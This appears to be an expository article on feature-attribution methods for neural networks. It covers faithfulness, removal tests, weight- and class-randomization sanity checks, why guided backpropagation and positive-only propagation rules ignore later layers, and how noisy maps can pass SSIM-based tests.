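# Sensitivity and Faithfulness in Feature-Attribution Explanations

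## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the tests called sensitivity

A feature-attribution explanation, also called an attribution map or just a map, is a list of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to show how much that part contributed to one output of the model. An attribution method is the procedure that produces a map from a model and an input. For a text model, the parts are words. For an image classifier, which takes in pixels and returns a score for each class of object, the parts are pixels, and people usually view their attribution scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

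Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For a large network, researchers have no known correct map to check these explanations against, so they use indirect tests. Several of these tests, though quite different, are called sensitivity.

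Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model small enough to check by hand. It predicts the capital C that an investor will hold in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, so that C = 105,000 + 10,000 = $115,000. One map for this prediction is (1.05, 10), the amount the total rises for each extra dollar in each investment. Another is (105,000, 10,000), the part of the total that came from each investment. Both maps are correct, though they rank the investments in opposite order. An investor would use the first to decide where to put the next dollar and the second to see where the $115,000 came from. Whether a map is correct depends on the question it is meant to answer, and much of the trouble with sensitivity tests comes from this.

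### How the common methods work

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, here (1.05, 10). Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives (105,000, 10,000). Both methods use the slope at a single point, so they go wrong where a function has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both methods score the only feature as nearly irrelevant.

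Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids this by averaging. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of features. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

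IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the flattened example gets its full attribution of 0.993. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value, runs the model again, and uses the drop in the output as the score, so it needs no gradients. The resulting map depends on the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares over a photograph, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

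Shapley values come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. With d features there are 2^d subsets to evaluate, so for most models programs work from a sample. The result can differ from Integrated Gradients even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller of the two along the whole path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither feature raises the output until the other has also been switched. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

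Three further methods work through the layers of a neural network.

- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some pattern at each position. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds up the grids with those averages as weights, and sets negative values to zero. Stretching the result to the size of the image gives a blurry map.
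- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but, at every ReLU (a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero), also sets the negative gradient entries to zero.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. The rules for dividing vary. Ancona and colleagues prove that under one common rule, in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP gives the same map as gradient times input.

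### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language processing, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and wrongly believe that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

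An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look more plausible, so they follow the model when it is right and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human ratings as evidence of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. For a similar reason, they rule out comparing explanations with correct answers provided by humans. In Sundararajan and colleagues' paper, for example, the map for a photograph of a butterfly also highlights the leaf. A comparison with a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would penalize the map for including the leaf,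 yet the classifier may well have used it.

The definition doesn't specify what a reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal answer, but they found three assumptions that existing tests rely on.

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models with identical decisions differently.
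- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ between similar inputs with similar outputs.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg need this one before a heatmap can count as faithful at all.

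They do not endorse these assumptions, and they say so explicitly about linearity. Linearity fails even for a model as simple as x₁·x₂, where moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1 but changing either feature alone leaves it at 0. Assigning scores to the two features therefore requires a convention for dividing their joint effect.

The model assumption obscures a choice between two things a map could describe, the network's input-output function and its internal computation. Consider two small networks, one that computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and one that computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both always return the larger input, but by different steps. Faithfulness to the input-output function requires only a correct account of how the output depends on the features, so both networks should receive the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a rule, called implementation invariance,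 and criticize LRP for breaking it. They argue that a network with spare parameters can end training with different weights that yield the same function, and that a map should not depend on such accidents. Faithfulness to the internal computation is a stricter standard, under which a difference between the two maps might be correct. But a list of one score per input cannot record intermediate steps, so it is poorly suited to describing the computation. Most of the tests that follow check faithfulness to the function. Replacing a network's weights normally changes both the function and the steps, so a test based on it cannot easily separate their effects on the map.

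Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, they say, so it will misrepresent the model's reasoning on some inputs, and a critic can refute any method by finding one. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or region of inputs. Their claim that explanations always lose information is too strong for all models, since the investment model has maps with no error, but it is hard to dispute for large networks. Ancona and colleagues' experiments give some support to grading faithfulness by task. A very shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word adding to the score regardless of its neighbours, and all the methods they tried on it were equivalent. On a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got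 even the sign of a contribution wrong.

### Removal tests

The usual way to measure faithfulness is a removal test, which ranks the features by score, deletes or masks them from the top down, and records how far the model's output falls. If the high-scoring features drove the output, it should fall fast. In the investment example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by $105,000, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by $10,000. The map of amounts does well because it ranks x₁ first. The map of rates ranks x₂ first and does badly, although it contains no mistake, because the test measures amounts rather than rates.

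Sarpong and Commey describe the main variants. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those features are kept. Deletion curves plot the output as features are removed one by one, and insertion curves plot it as they are added back to a blank or blurred input. ROAR ("remove and retrain") masks the top features throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat sufficiency as a check for false negatives, which are important features the map has missed. They distinguish it from approximation accuracy, which is how closely the outputs an explanation implies match the model's actual outputs.

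A removal test may not show which of two attribution maps is better, even on a single image. Ancona and colleagues took an image of a handwritten zero and removed pixels in the order given by each map. At first the output changed faster with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion better captures the effect of each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many. Removing pixels also produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, which limits the use of removal tests for judging other tests.

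### Five things called sensitivity

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the full-length *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "sensitivity", for example, as another word for robustness, mainly the tendency of an explanation to change when the input changes. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) instead has a category called "Randomisation (Sensitivity)" and lists robustness separately. As a result, a reader who learns that a method is "highly sensitive" cannot tell whether that is good or bad.

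| Sensitivity to | What the tester varies | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random weights replace the learned ones | More change in the map |
| Training labels | A second model learns from shuffled labels | More change in the map |
| The class explained | The map explains a different class score | More change in the map |
| One input feature | One feature differs between baseline and input | A non-zero score if the output changes |
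| Small input changes | The input moves slightly | Less change in the map |

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced tests of whether attribution maps are sensitive to a network's weights and to its training labels. The weight-randomization test, known in the literature as the model parameter randomization test, compares the map from a trained network with the map from a network that has the same architecture but random weights. The label-randomization test compares it with the map from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. This second network can only memorise the labels. It was trained to more than 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if randomizing the diagnoses on a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps explained nothing about the link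 between a scan and its diagnosis.

Sensitivity to the class being explained gets less attention. An image classifier has one output per class, so a single picture has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The Random Logit test compares the map for one class with the map for another class chosen at random. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) classifies both this test and weight randomization as randomization metrics. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) describes such metrics as measuring how far explanations deteriorate as randomness is introduced.

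Sensitivity to one input feature is a rule about attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues require a non-zero score for a feature whose change alone alters the output (the feature-sensitivity axiom) and a score of zero for a feature on which the function does not depend (the dummy axiom). Sensitivity-n, introduced by Ancona and colleagues, is also a rule about scores, but it applies to the summed scores of groups of features.

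For small input changes, by contrast, lower sensitivity is considered better. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map over all inputs within a small distance of the original. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still lists it as a robustness metric on which lower values are better. Subhash and colleagues caution that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing function may have to change fast too.

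Two correct maps for the investment model show that the senses of "sensitivity" have little to do with each other. The gradient map is the pair of weights, so it changes whenever the weights do but not when the amounts invested change. It is therefore fully sensitive to the weights, with a max-sensitivity of exactly zero. The gradient-times-input map also changes with the weights, but a change of size r in the investments can change it by as much as 10r.

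### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail their tests cannot support tasks that need explanations faithful to the model or to the process behind the data. Sarpong and Commey call the same tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing a test is necessary for faithfulness if every faithful map passes, and sufficient if every map that passes is faithful. One faithful map that fails would therefore refute necessity, and one unfaithful map that passes would refute sufficiency.

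| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Consistent with both claims | Refutes "necessary" |
| Unfaithful map | Refutes "sufficient" | Consistent with both claims |

Passing the class test, which checks whether a map changes with the class being explained, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to be faithful. Suppose a scanner outputs the probability of a tumour and the probability of no tumour. The two sum to one, so a pixel that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A gradient map that shows the size of each effect but not its sign is therefore identical for both classes, and it fails the test even though the sizes are accurate. A procedure that draws new random scores for each class passes the test, even though its scores are unrelated to how the model works.

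A weaker claim, between these two, is that a test may check one component of faithfulness, which is part of a correct description of the model but leaves the rest of the description open. A test can still be useful evidence even if both strong claims about it are false, provided that unfaithful maps fail it much more often than faithful ones do. Counterexamples do not show how often each kind of map fails, so they cannot settle whether a test is useful in this way.

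Jacovi and Goldberg object to rejecting a method over one bad case. That objection does not apply here, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every map. Their point that faithfulness comes in degrees does matter, because no sharp line separates faithful from unfaithful maps for a large network. The clearest counterexamples therefore use models so simple that nobody disputes which map is correct.

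A removal test scores one map, while a weight-randomization test compares two maps that one method produced from two models, so its result concerns the method. The verdict on a map can easily differ from the verdict on the method. A procedure that returned (105,000, 10,000) for every model and every input would give a correct map for the investment example but be worthless as a method. Gradient times input is exact for linear models with a zero baseline, but it detects almost nothing in the flattened function above. When researchers report that a method passes, they usually mean that it did so on average, over some images and a few networks. Sarpong and Commey stress that results on the randomization tests depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset. A failure on those terms does not prove that any particular map is wrong. Showing that a method can be faithful without passing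 takes more than one correct map, because the method has to be faithful to both the trained model and the random one and still produce maps too alike to pass.

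## Testing whether a map depends on the model's weights

A trained network's weights hold what it learned from its data. In their weight-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues replace these weights with random values and compare the maps from before and after. If the map for a photograph of a bird looks the same once the network can no longer recognise birds, the map was not showing how the network recognised them.

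### The procedure

Adebayo and colleagues randomize weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works back towards the image, randomizing one more layer at each step until the whole network is random. This shows how the map changes as the network loses more of what it learned. Layer-by-layer randomization tests which layers the map depends on by randomizing one layer at a time and leaving all the others trained. The researchers drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

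Their main model was Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 blocks. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Before randomization, Inception v3 had the right class among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time, and the small networks reached test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%.

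To compare maps, they used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which is how far two maps agree on the order of the pixels, computed on the signed scores.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs, so that a strongly negative pixel counts as important.
- SSIM, an image-similarity index that equals 1 for identical images.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of an image.

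They compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to see what scores unrelated maps get on these measures. The average SSIM was 0.00027, and the other measures were also close to zero. But they set no cut-off for how much a map had to change to pass, and judged the results from curves and pictures.

The label-randomization test used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Both networks in the test are trained, so it compares one that has learned a rule that carries over to new images with one that has memorised its training labels.

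### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed with random weights and with shuffled labels. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, also changed substantially with shuffled labels.

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues report that both methods' maps stayed the same on every architecture and dataset, however much of the network they randomized. One network estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. (A bug, described below, affected some of these results.) With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit,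 so a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the three measures of this kind of resemblance stayed high. The signed rank correlation, however, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient times input behaved the same way. The outline persists because both methods multiply by the input. If a background pixel is 0 and the baseline is 0, its score is 0 whatever the weights are, so a digit on a black background always shows up as a digit. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image by two different sets of random numbers, and the image dominated both products.

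Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve was at the top of the chart with those of the two methods that failed, so a tester who used SSIM alone might have failed it too. Its SSIM may have been high because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can have similar structure even when they highlight different places.

### The comparison with an edge detector

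An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using training data or a model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps for the same photographs and found a strong resemblance, closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges often fall on the object that the network named, so a viewer who already knows the network's answer tends to read them as the reason for it.

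They also show how edges can get into a map without any learning. Take a network with one 3×3 filter w, which slides over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The slope of the output with respect to pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an even patch of sky, the ReLUs around every pixel are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the scores differ and the edge stands out. This happens with a random filter as well as a trained one.

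The gradient map of this small network is still right, since it gives the true slope for every pixel. A tester therefore can't judge whether a map is right by whether it looks edge-like or sensible, and has to change the model to find out.

### The argument that passing is necessary

The case against a method that fails can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A faithful map correctly describes how a particular model's output depends on its input features.
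2. Replacing the learned weights with random ones changes how the output depends on the features.
3. When two models depend on their features in different ways, their correct maps differ.
4. So a method that gives both models the same map is wrong about at least one of them.

Every step holds for the gradient map of a linear model such as the investment example, where new weights mean a new correct map.

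Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, apply a similar argument to single layers. They reason that if randomizing a layer leaves the map unchanged, the method is not using that part of the network and cannot faithfully depict the decision. They conclude that sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

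Premise 2 is safe when all of a good classifier's weights are randomized, because its accuracy collapses. It is less safe for a single layer. Sriram and Conati cite preliminary work suggesting that some layers matter much more than others. If randomizing an unimportant layer hardly changes the function, a faithful map should hardly change either. Sriram and Conati suggest testing only the critical layers when those are known.

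Premise 3 is more doubtful, because a map is a short summary and two different functions can share one. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because it doesn't identify which model the method explained incorrectly, and a user normally cares only about the trained one. The argument also doesn't specify how much a map must change, even though the maps being judged in practice are nearly always similar rather than identical.

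Adebayo and colleagues argue that the task determines whether a map must depend on the model's weights. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the data or the model that leave its output the same. They say a user should reject a method for a given task if one of its invariances conflicts with that task. Debugging a network requires knowing what its learned weights do, so a map that is the same for all weights is useless for debugging. But they allow that such a map may still reflect the network's architecture, which can be worth understanding because even untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from images and fill in missing parts. They recommend using a weight-independent map only where knowledge of the architecture is enough, and they describe their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

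### Why some maps barely depend on the later layers

A method can run backwards through every layer of a network and still produce a map that hardly depends on some of them. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains how this happens in guided backpropagation. It starts with a small random network in which one convolutional layer feeds a layer that computes the class scores.

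Each filter looks at a small patch of the image and switches on if its product with the patch is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are on, weighted by their effect on the class score, and leaves out those with a negative effect. Now split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. For every filter that is on, the part along the patch is positive. The parts at right angles point in all directions, so they cancel when there are many filters. What remains is the patch. In symbols, if the entries of a filter w have mean zero and standard deviation c, and y is the patch, the average contribution, counting the filters that are off as zero, is

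E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖.

Doing this for every patch approximately rebuilds the image, whichever class the user asked about. The plain gradient keeps the filters with negative effects, which cancel the others and leave noise, the correct result for a random network.

This works only if the patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are enough to recover a 3×3 colour patch with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a network without convolutions, where each unit takes the whole image as input, could not match a convolutional network with 64 filters, even with 70,000 hidden units.

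The result changes somewhat with trained weights. Filters in the first layer of a trained network tend to respond to edges, so flat patches don't activate them and drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They also looked at VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In the first fully connected layer, the guided backpropagation maps of different units were nearly the same, so it made little difference how the later layers combined them.

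One experiment tested whether guided backpropagation maps depend on the model's weights by loading trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. Once the network had its trained weights up to the start of the fifth convolutional block, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. But randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Guided backpropagation maps therefore depend mainly on the early weights that pick out edges and textures.

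Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related problem in a wider group of methods that change the rules of backpropagation in *When Explanations Lie*. One rule they studied, used in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes each unit's relevance down only to the units that contributed positively to it. This amounts to multiplying at every layer by a matrix with no negative entries.

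A small example shows the effect of repeated multiplication. Suppose each layer has a left and a right unit, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that lower layer. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the left unit, and one of class B starts with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Class A (left, right) | Class B (left, right) |
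|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The later layers can then change only the map's overall scale or sign, and software usually removes the scale before displaying the map. If some entries are negative, differences need not shrink, which is why the plain gradient doesn't have this problem.

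To measure the effect in real networks, they fed two random relevance vectors into a late layer, propagated both back, and recorded how closely their directions agreed. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, mainly on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard classifier. Nearly all of the modified methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The main exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other during propagation. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

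Sixt and colleagues' theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so they rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories could describe known behaviour but not predict anything new. This seems unfair to Sixt and colleagues, given their DeepLIFT experiment. The paper proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision, not scores of the inputs. If so, the maps may still be informative, but people who read them as attribution maps are misreading them.

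### Class sensitivity

A classifier uses the same layers for every class except the last layer, where each class has its own weights. Switching the explanation from "cat" to "dog" only swaps one class's weights for the other's. Class sensitivity is therefore closely related to sensitivity to the last layer's weights, and a method that doesn't use the last layer should fail both tests. When Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class, the methods that converge had an SSIM very close to 1, and the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split into the same two groups when the researchers randomized the weights.

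Nie and colleagues tested class sensitivity differently, by slightly altering a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured class sensitivity on two collections of photographs and two networks. For each image, they computed the correlation between the map for the class with the highest score and the map for the class with the lowest. These are the averages:

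| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. Contrastive excitation backpropagation uses the positive-only rule but subtracts a map for "not this class" from the map for the class.

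Li and colleagues say that a good method's maps for different classes should have a correlation near or below zero, though they add that a low value does not make a method good. Even as a necessary condition, this is too strict. The gradient is the exact slope of each class score, so if its maps for two classes have a correlation of 0.461, the two scores respond to some of the same pixels. This is not surprising, because the scores share almost all of their layers. A method that brought the correlation down to zero would hide a real feature of the network. But these shared pixels do not explain the correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation, because the true slopes on the same networks differed much more than its maps did.

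A low correlation also doesn't mean that a method avoids the convergence problem. According to Sixt and colleagues, the contrastive method is sensitive to the class because it changes the rule in the final layer, which introduces negative values there. The matrices below that layer are still non-negative, and with more fully connected layers the method's maps would again stop depending on the class.

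### The bug in the original code

Part of the original evidence against guided backpropagation was wrong. Sixt and colleagues report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. This fits the finding that random weights in the first convolutional layer blur the map. The claim that the maps never changed, whichever layer was random, is therefore unreliable. The X-ray example may have the same fault, since it used a network whose layers were all random.

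Sriram and Conati write that the flawed code produced the insensitive maps, and that it is unclear whether the two methods would have failed without it. This goes further than the footnote, which concerns only early layers. In their own runs with other software, Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps stayed identical when they randomized the last layer, and they continue to list the method among those that fail. The analysis by Nie and colleagues and the correlation of 0.99 between classes also suggest that the method fails even without the flawed code.

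A narrower finding still holds. Guided backpropagation maps depend on the early filters and hardly at all on the later layers, which turn the filters' output into a decision about the class. This is still a serious fault in a method meant to explain that decision, though it may matter less in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and can be predicted from local, low-level features.

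### How much change counts as a pass

Without a threshold, two readers can see the same maps and disagree about whether a method passed. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, where they applied the tests to networks that locate and name objects in a picture. They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors, using 15 images for the weight test. They scored the changes by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map's texture had changed.

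All the methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on the detector SSD. On a third detector, Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues count every method as passing in their discussion, but beside the pictures they describe Faster R-CNN as failing. SSIM did not resolve this inconsistency, because the random version of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern and SSIM rated the maps as similar based on that pattern, even though it had shifted across the image.

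They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. For example, guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0, because that detector has no ReLUs where the method's special rule would apply. A result for guided backpropagation on one architecture may therefore not hold on another.

Sriram and Conati measure whether a map has changed instead of judging it by eye. They randomize one layer at a time and count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original map is below 0.99. This threshold comes from research on image quality in which people rated how similar two pictures looked. Values of 0.99 and above correspond to "excellent" similarity, 0.95 to 0.99 to "good", and 0.88 to 0.95 to "fair". Sriram and Conati score a method on a whole dataset by averaging 1 − SSIM over all layers and images, and the method passes if the average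 is at least 0.01.

They applied this to seven methods: the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. They used five architectures and 900 ImageNet images, and every method passed on every architecture.

A method that ignores the weights entirely, such as an edge detector, would score exactly 0 and fail this threshold, but few other methods would fail. Two maps with an SSIM of 0.98 count as different, although people would call them similar and unrelated maps have an SSIM near 0. Averaging makes the test even easier to pass. Suppose a method's maps for Inception v3 have an SSIM of 0.8 when one of the 17 blocks is randomized and stay identical when any of the other 16 is. The average change is 0.2/17, or about 0.012, so the method passes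 even though its maps don't depend on 16 of the 17 blocks. Guided backpropagation's passes are therefore compatible with its insensitivity to the later layers.

Their scores are more useful than their verdicts. The scores of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM varied widely between architectures and were lowest on VGG-16 and the two ResNets, while the other methods scored consistently high. High scores also need careful interpretation. LIME scored the maximum of 1.0 on ResNet-50, which Sriram and Conati could not fully explain. LIME usually alters the image at random, so its map can change between two runs on the same network. A map of pure noise would also score close to 1. Comparing two runs on the undamaged network would show how much of LIME's score is unrelated to the weights.

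Sriram and Conati say they wanted to detect a minimal amount of change, and that others can set a stricter threshold. Few faithful methods will fail a threshold as lenient as theirs, so it is more plausible that passing is necessary for faithfulness, but a pass is very weak evidence that a method is faithful. A stricter threshold would have failed more of the methods that barely use the later layers, but also more of the faithful maps in cases where randomizing a layer hardly changes what the network computes.

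## Unfaithful maps that pass weight randomization

An unfaithful map can pass the weight-randomization test, because a map can change with the weights without describing the model. For example, a procedure that draws a new random score for every pixel each time it runs will pass without using the model. The SSIM between its maps for the trained and random networks will be close to 0, far below Sriram and Conati's threshold of 0.99.

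### Noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random scores do about as well on this test as any map can. SSIM compares two maps, A and B, one patch at a time:

SSIM = (2ab + C₁)/(a² + b² + C₁) × (2·cov + C₂)/(varA + varB + C₂)

Here a and b are the average scores in the patch, varA and varB are the variances of the scores, and cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero.

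Their Theorem 1 holds the averages fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The expected size of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

C₂/(varA + varB + C₂).

The bound holds because the first fraction can't be larger than 1, since 2ab is never more than a² + b², and the second is smallest when cov = 0. C₂ is usually 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1, so if both maps have a variance of 0.05, the bound is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. A map with no information therefore looks almost maximally sensitive to the weights.

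The theorem is about expected covariance. In any one patch, two random maps will agree or disagree slightly by chance, so the SSIM of that patch can exceed 0.009. These chance agreements and disagreements mostly cancel out over a whole image.

Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues show that, if negative covariances are again ruled out, unrelated maps have the lowest Spearman rank correlation and the highest mean squared difference after both maps are rescaled to the same overall size. This difference is 2 when the scores average zero, and in their experiments the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value.

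Adding noise to a map can hide the fact that it ignores the model. An edge detector's map stays the same when the weights are randomized, so it fails the test with an SSIM of 1. Suppose this map has a variance of 0.005, and someone adds fresh random noise with a variance of 0.045 on each run. The total variance is then 0.05, and the covariance between two runs is 0.005, because they share only the edges. The SSIM falls to (0.01 + 0.0009)/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 0.11, which is a much better test result even though the noise has made the map worse.

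Running the procedure twice on the same network would reveal the noise, as it would for LIME, but a procedure could easily pass this check by seeding its random number generator with the network's weights. It would then always give the same map for the same network and image, and an unrelated map after any change to the weights. Its scores would depend on every weight but contain no information about how the model uses its input.

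Gradient maps can look noisy even when computing them involves no randomness. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and each region has its own slopes. A deep network has so many regions that the slopes can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. Researchers call this gradient shattering. For example, suppose a function rises by 1 for each unit of x, with tiny zigzags of slope +5 and −5 added to it. The total slope at any point is either 6 or −4. Both are exact, but neither describes the overall rise. New weights would move the zigzags, so the gradient at a given point could change completely.

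According to Binder and colleagues, this is why gradient maps get some of the best scores on the test. The noise carries over to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to smoother methods such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

A noisy gradient is still the true slope, but because of the noise, a lower SSIM doesn't reliably indicate a better map. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should respond to the weights, but they recommend using similarity scores only to decide whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. In the published version of their paper (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023), they add that anyone who tunes a method's settings on this test may end up choosing noisier settings.

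### Weights that do not affect the prediction

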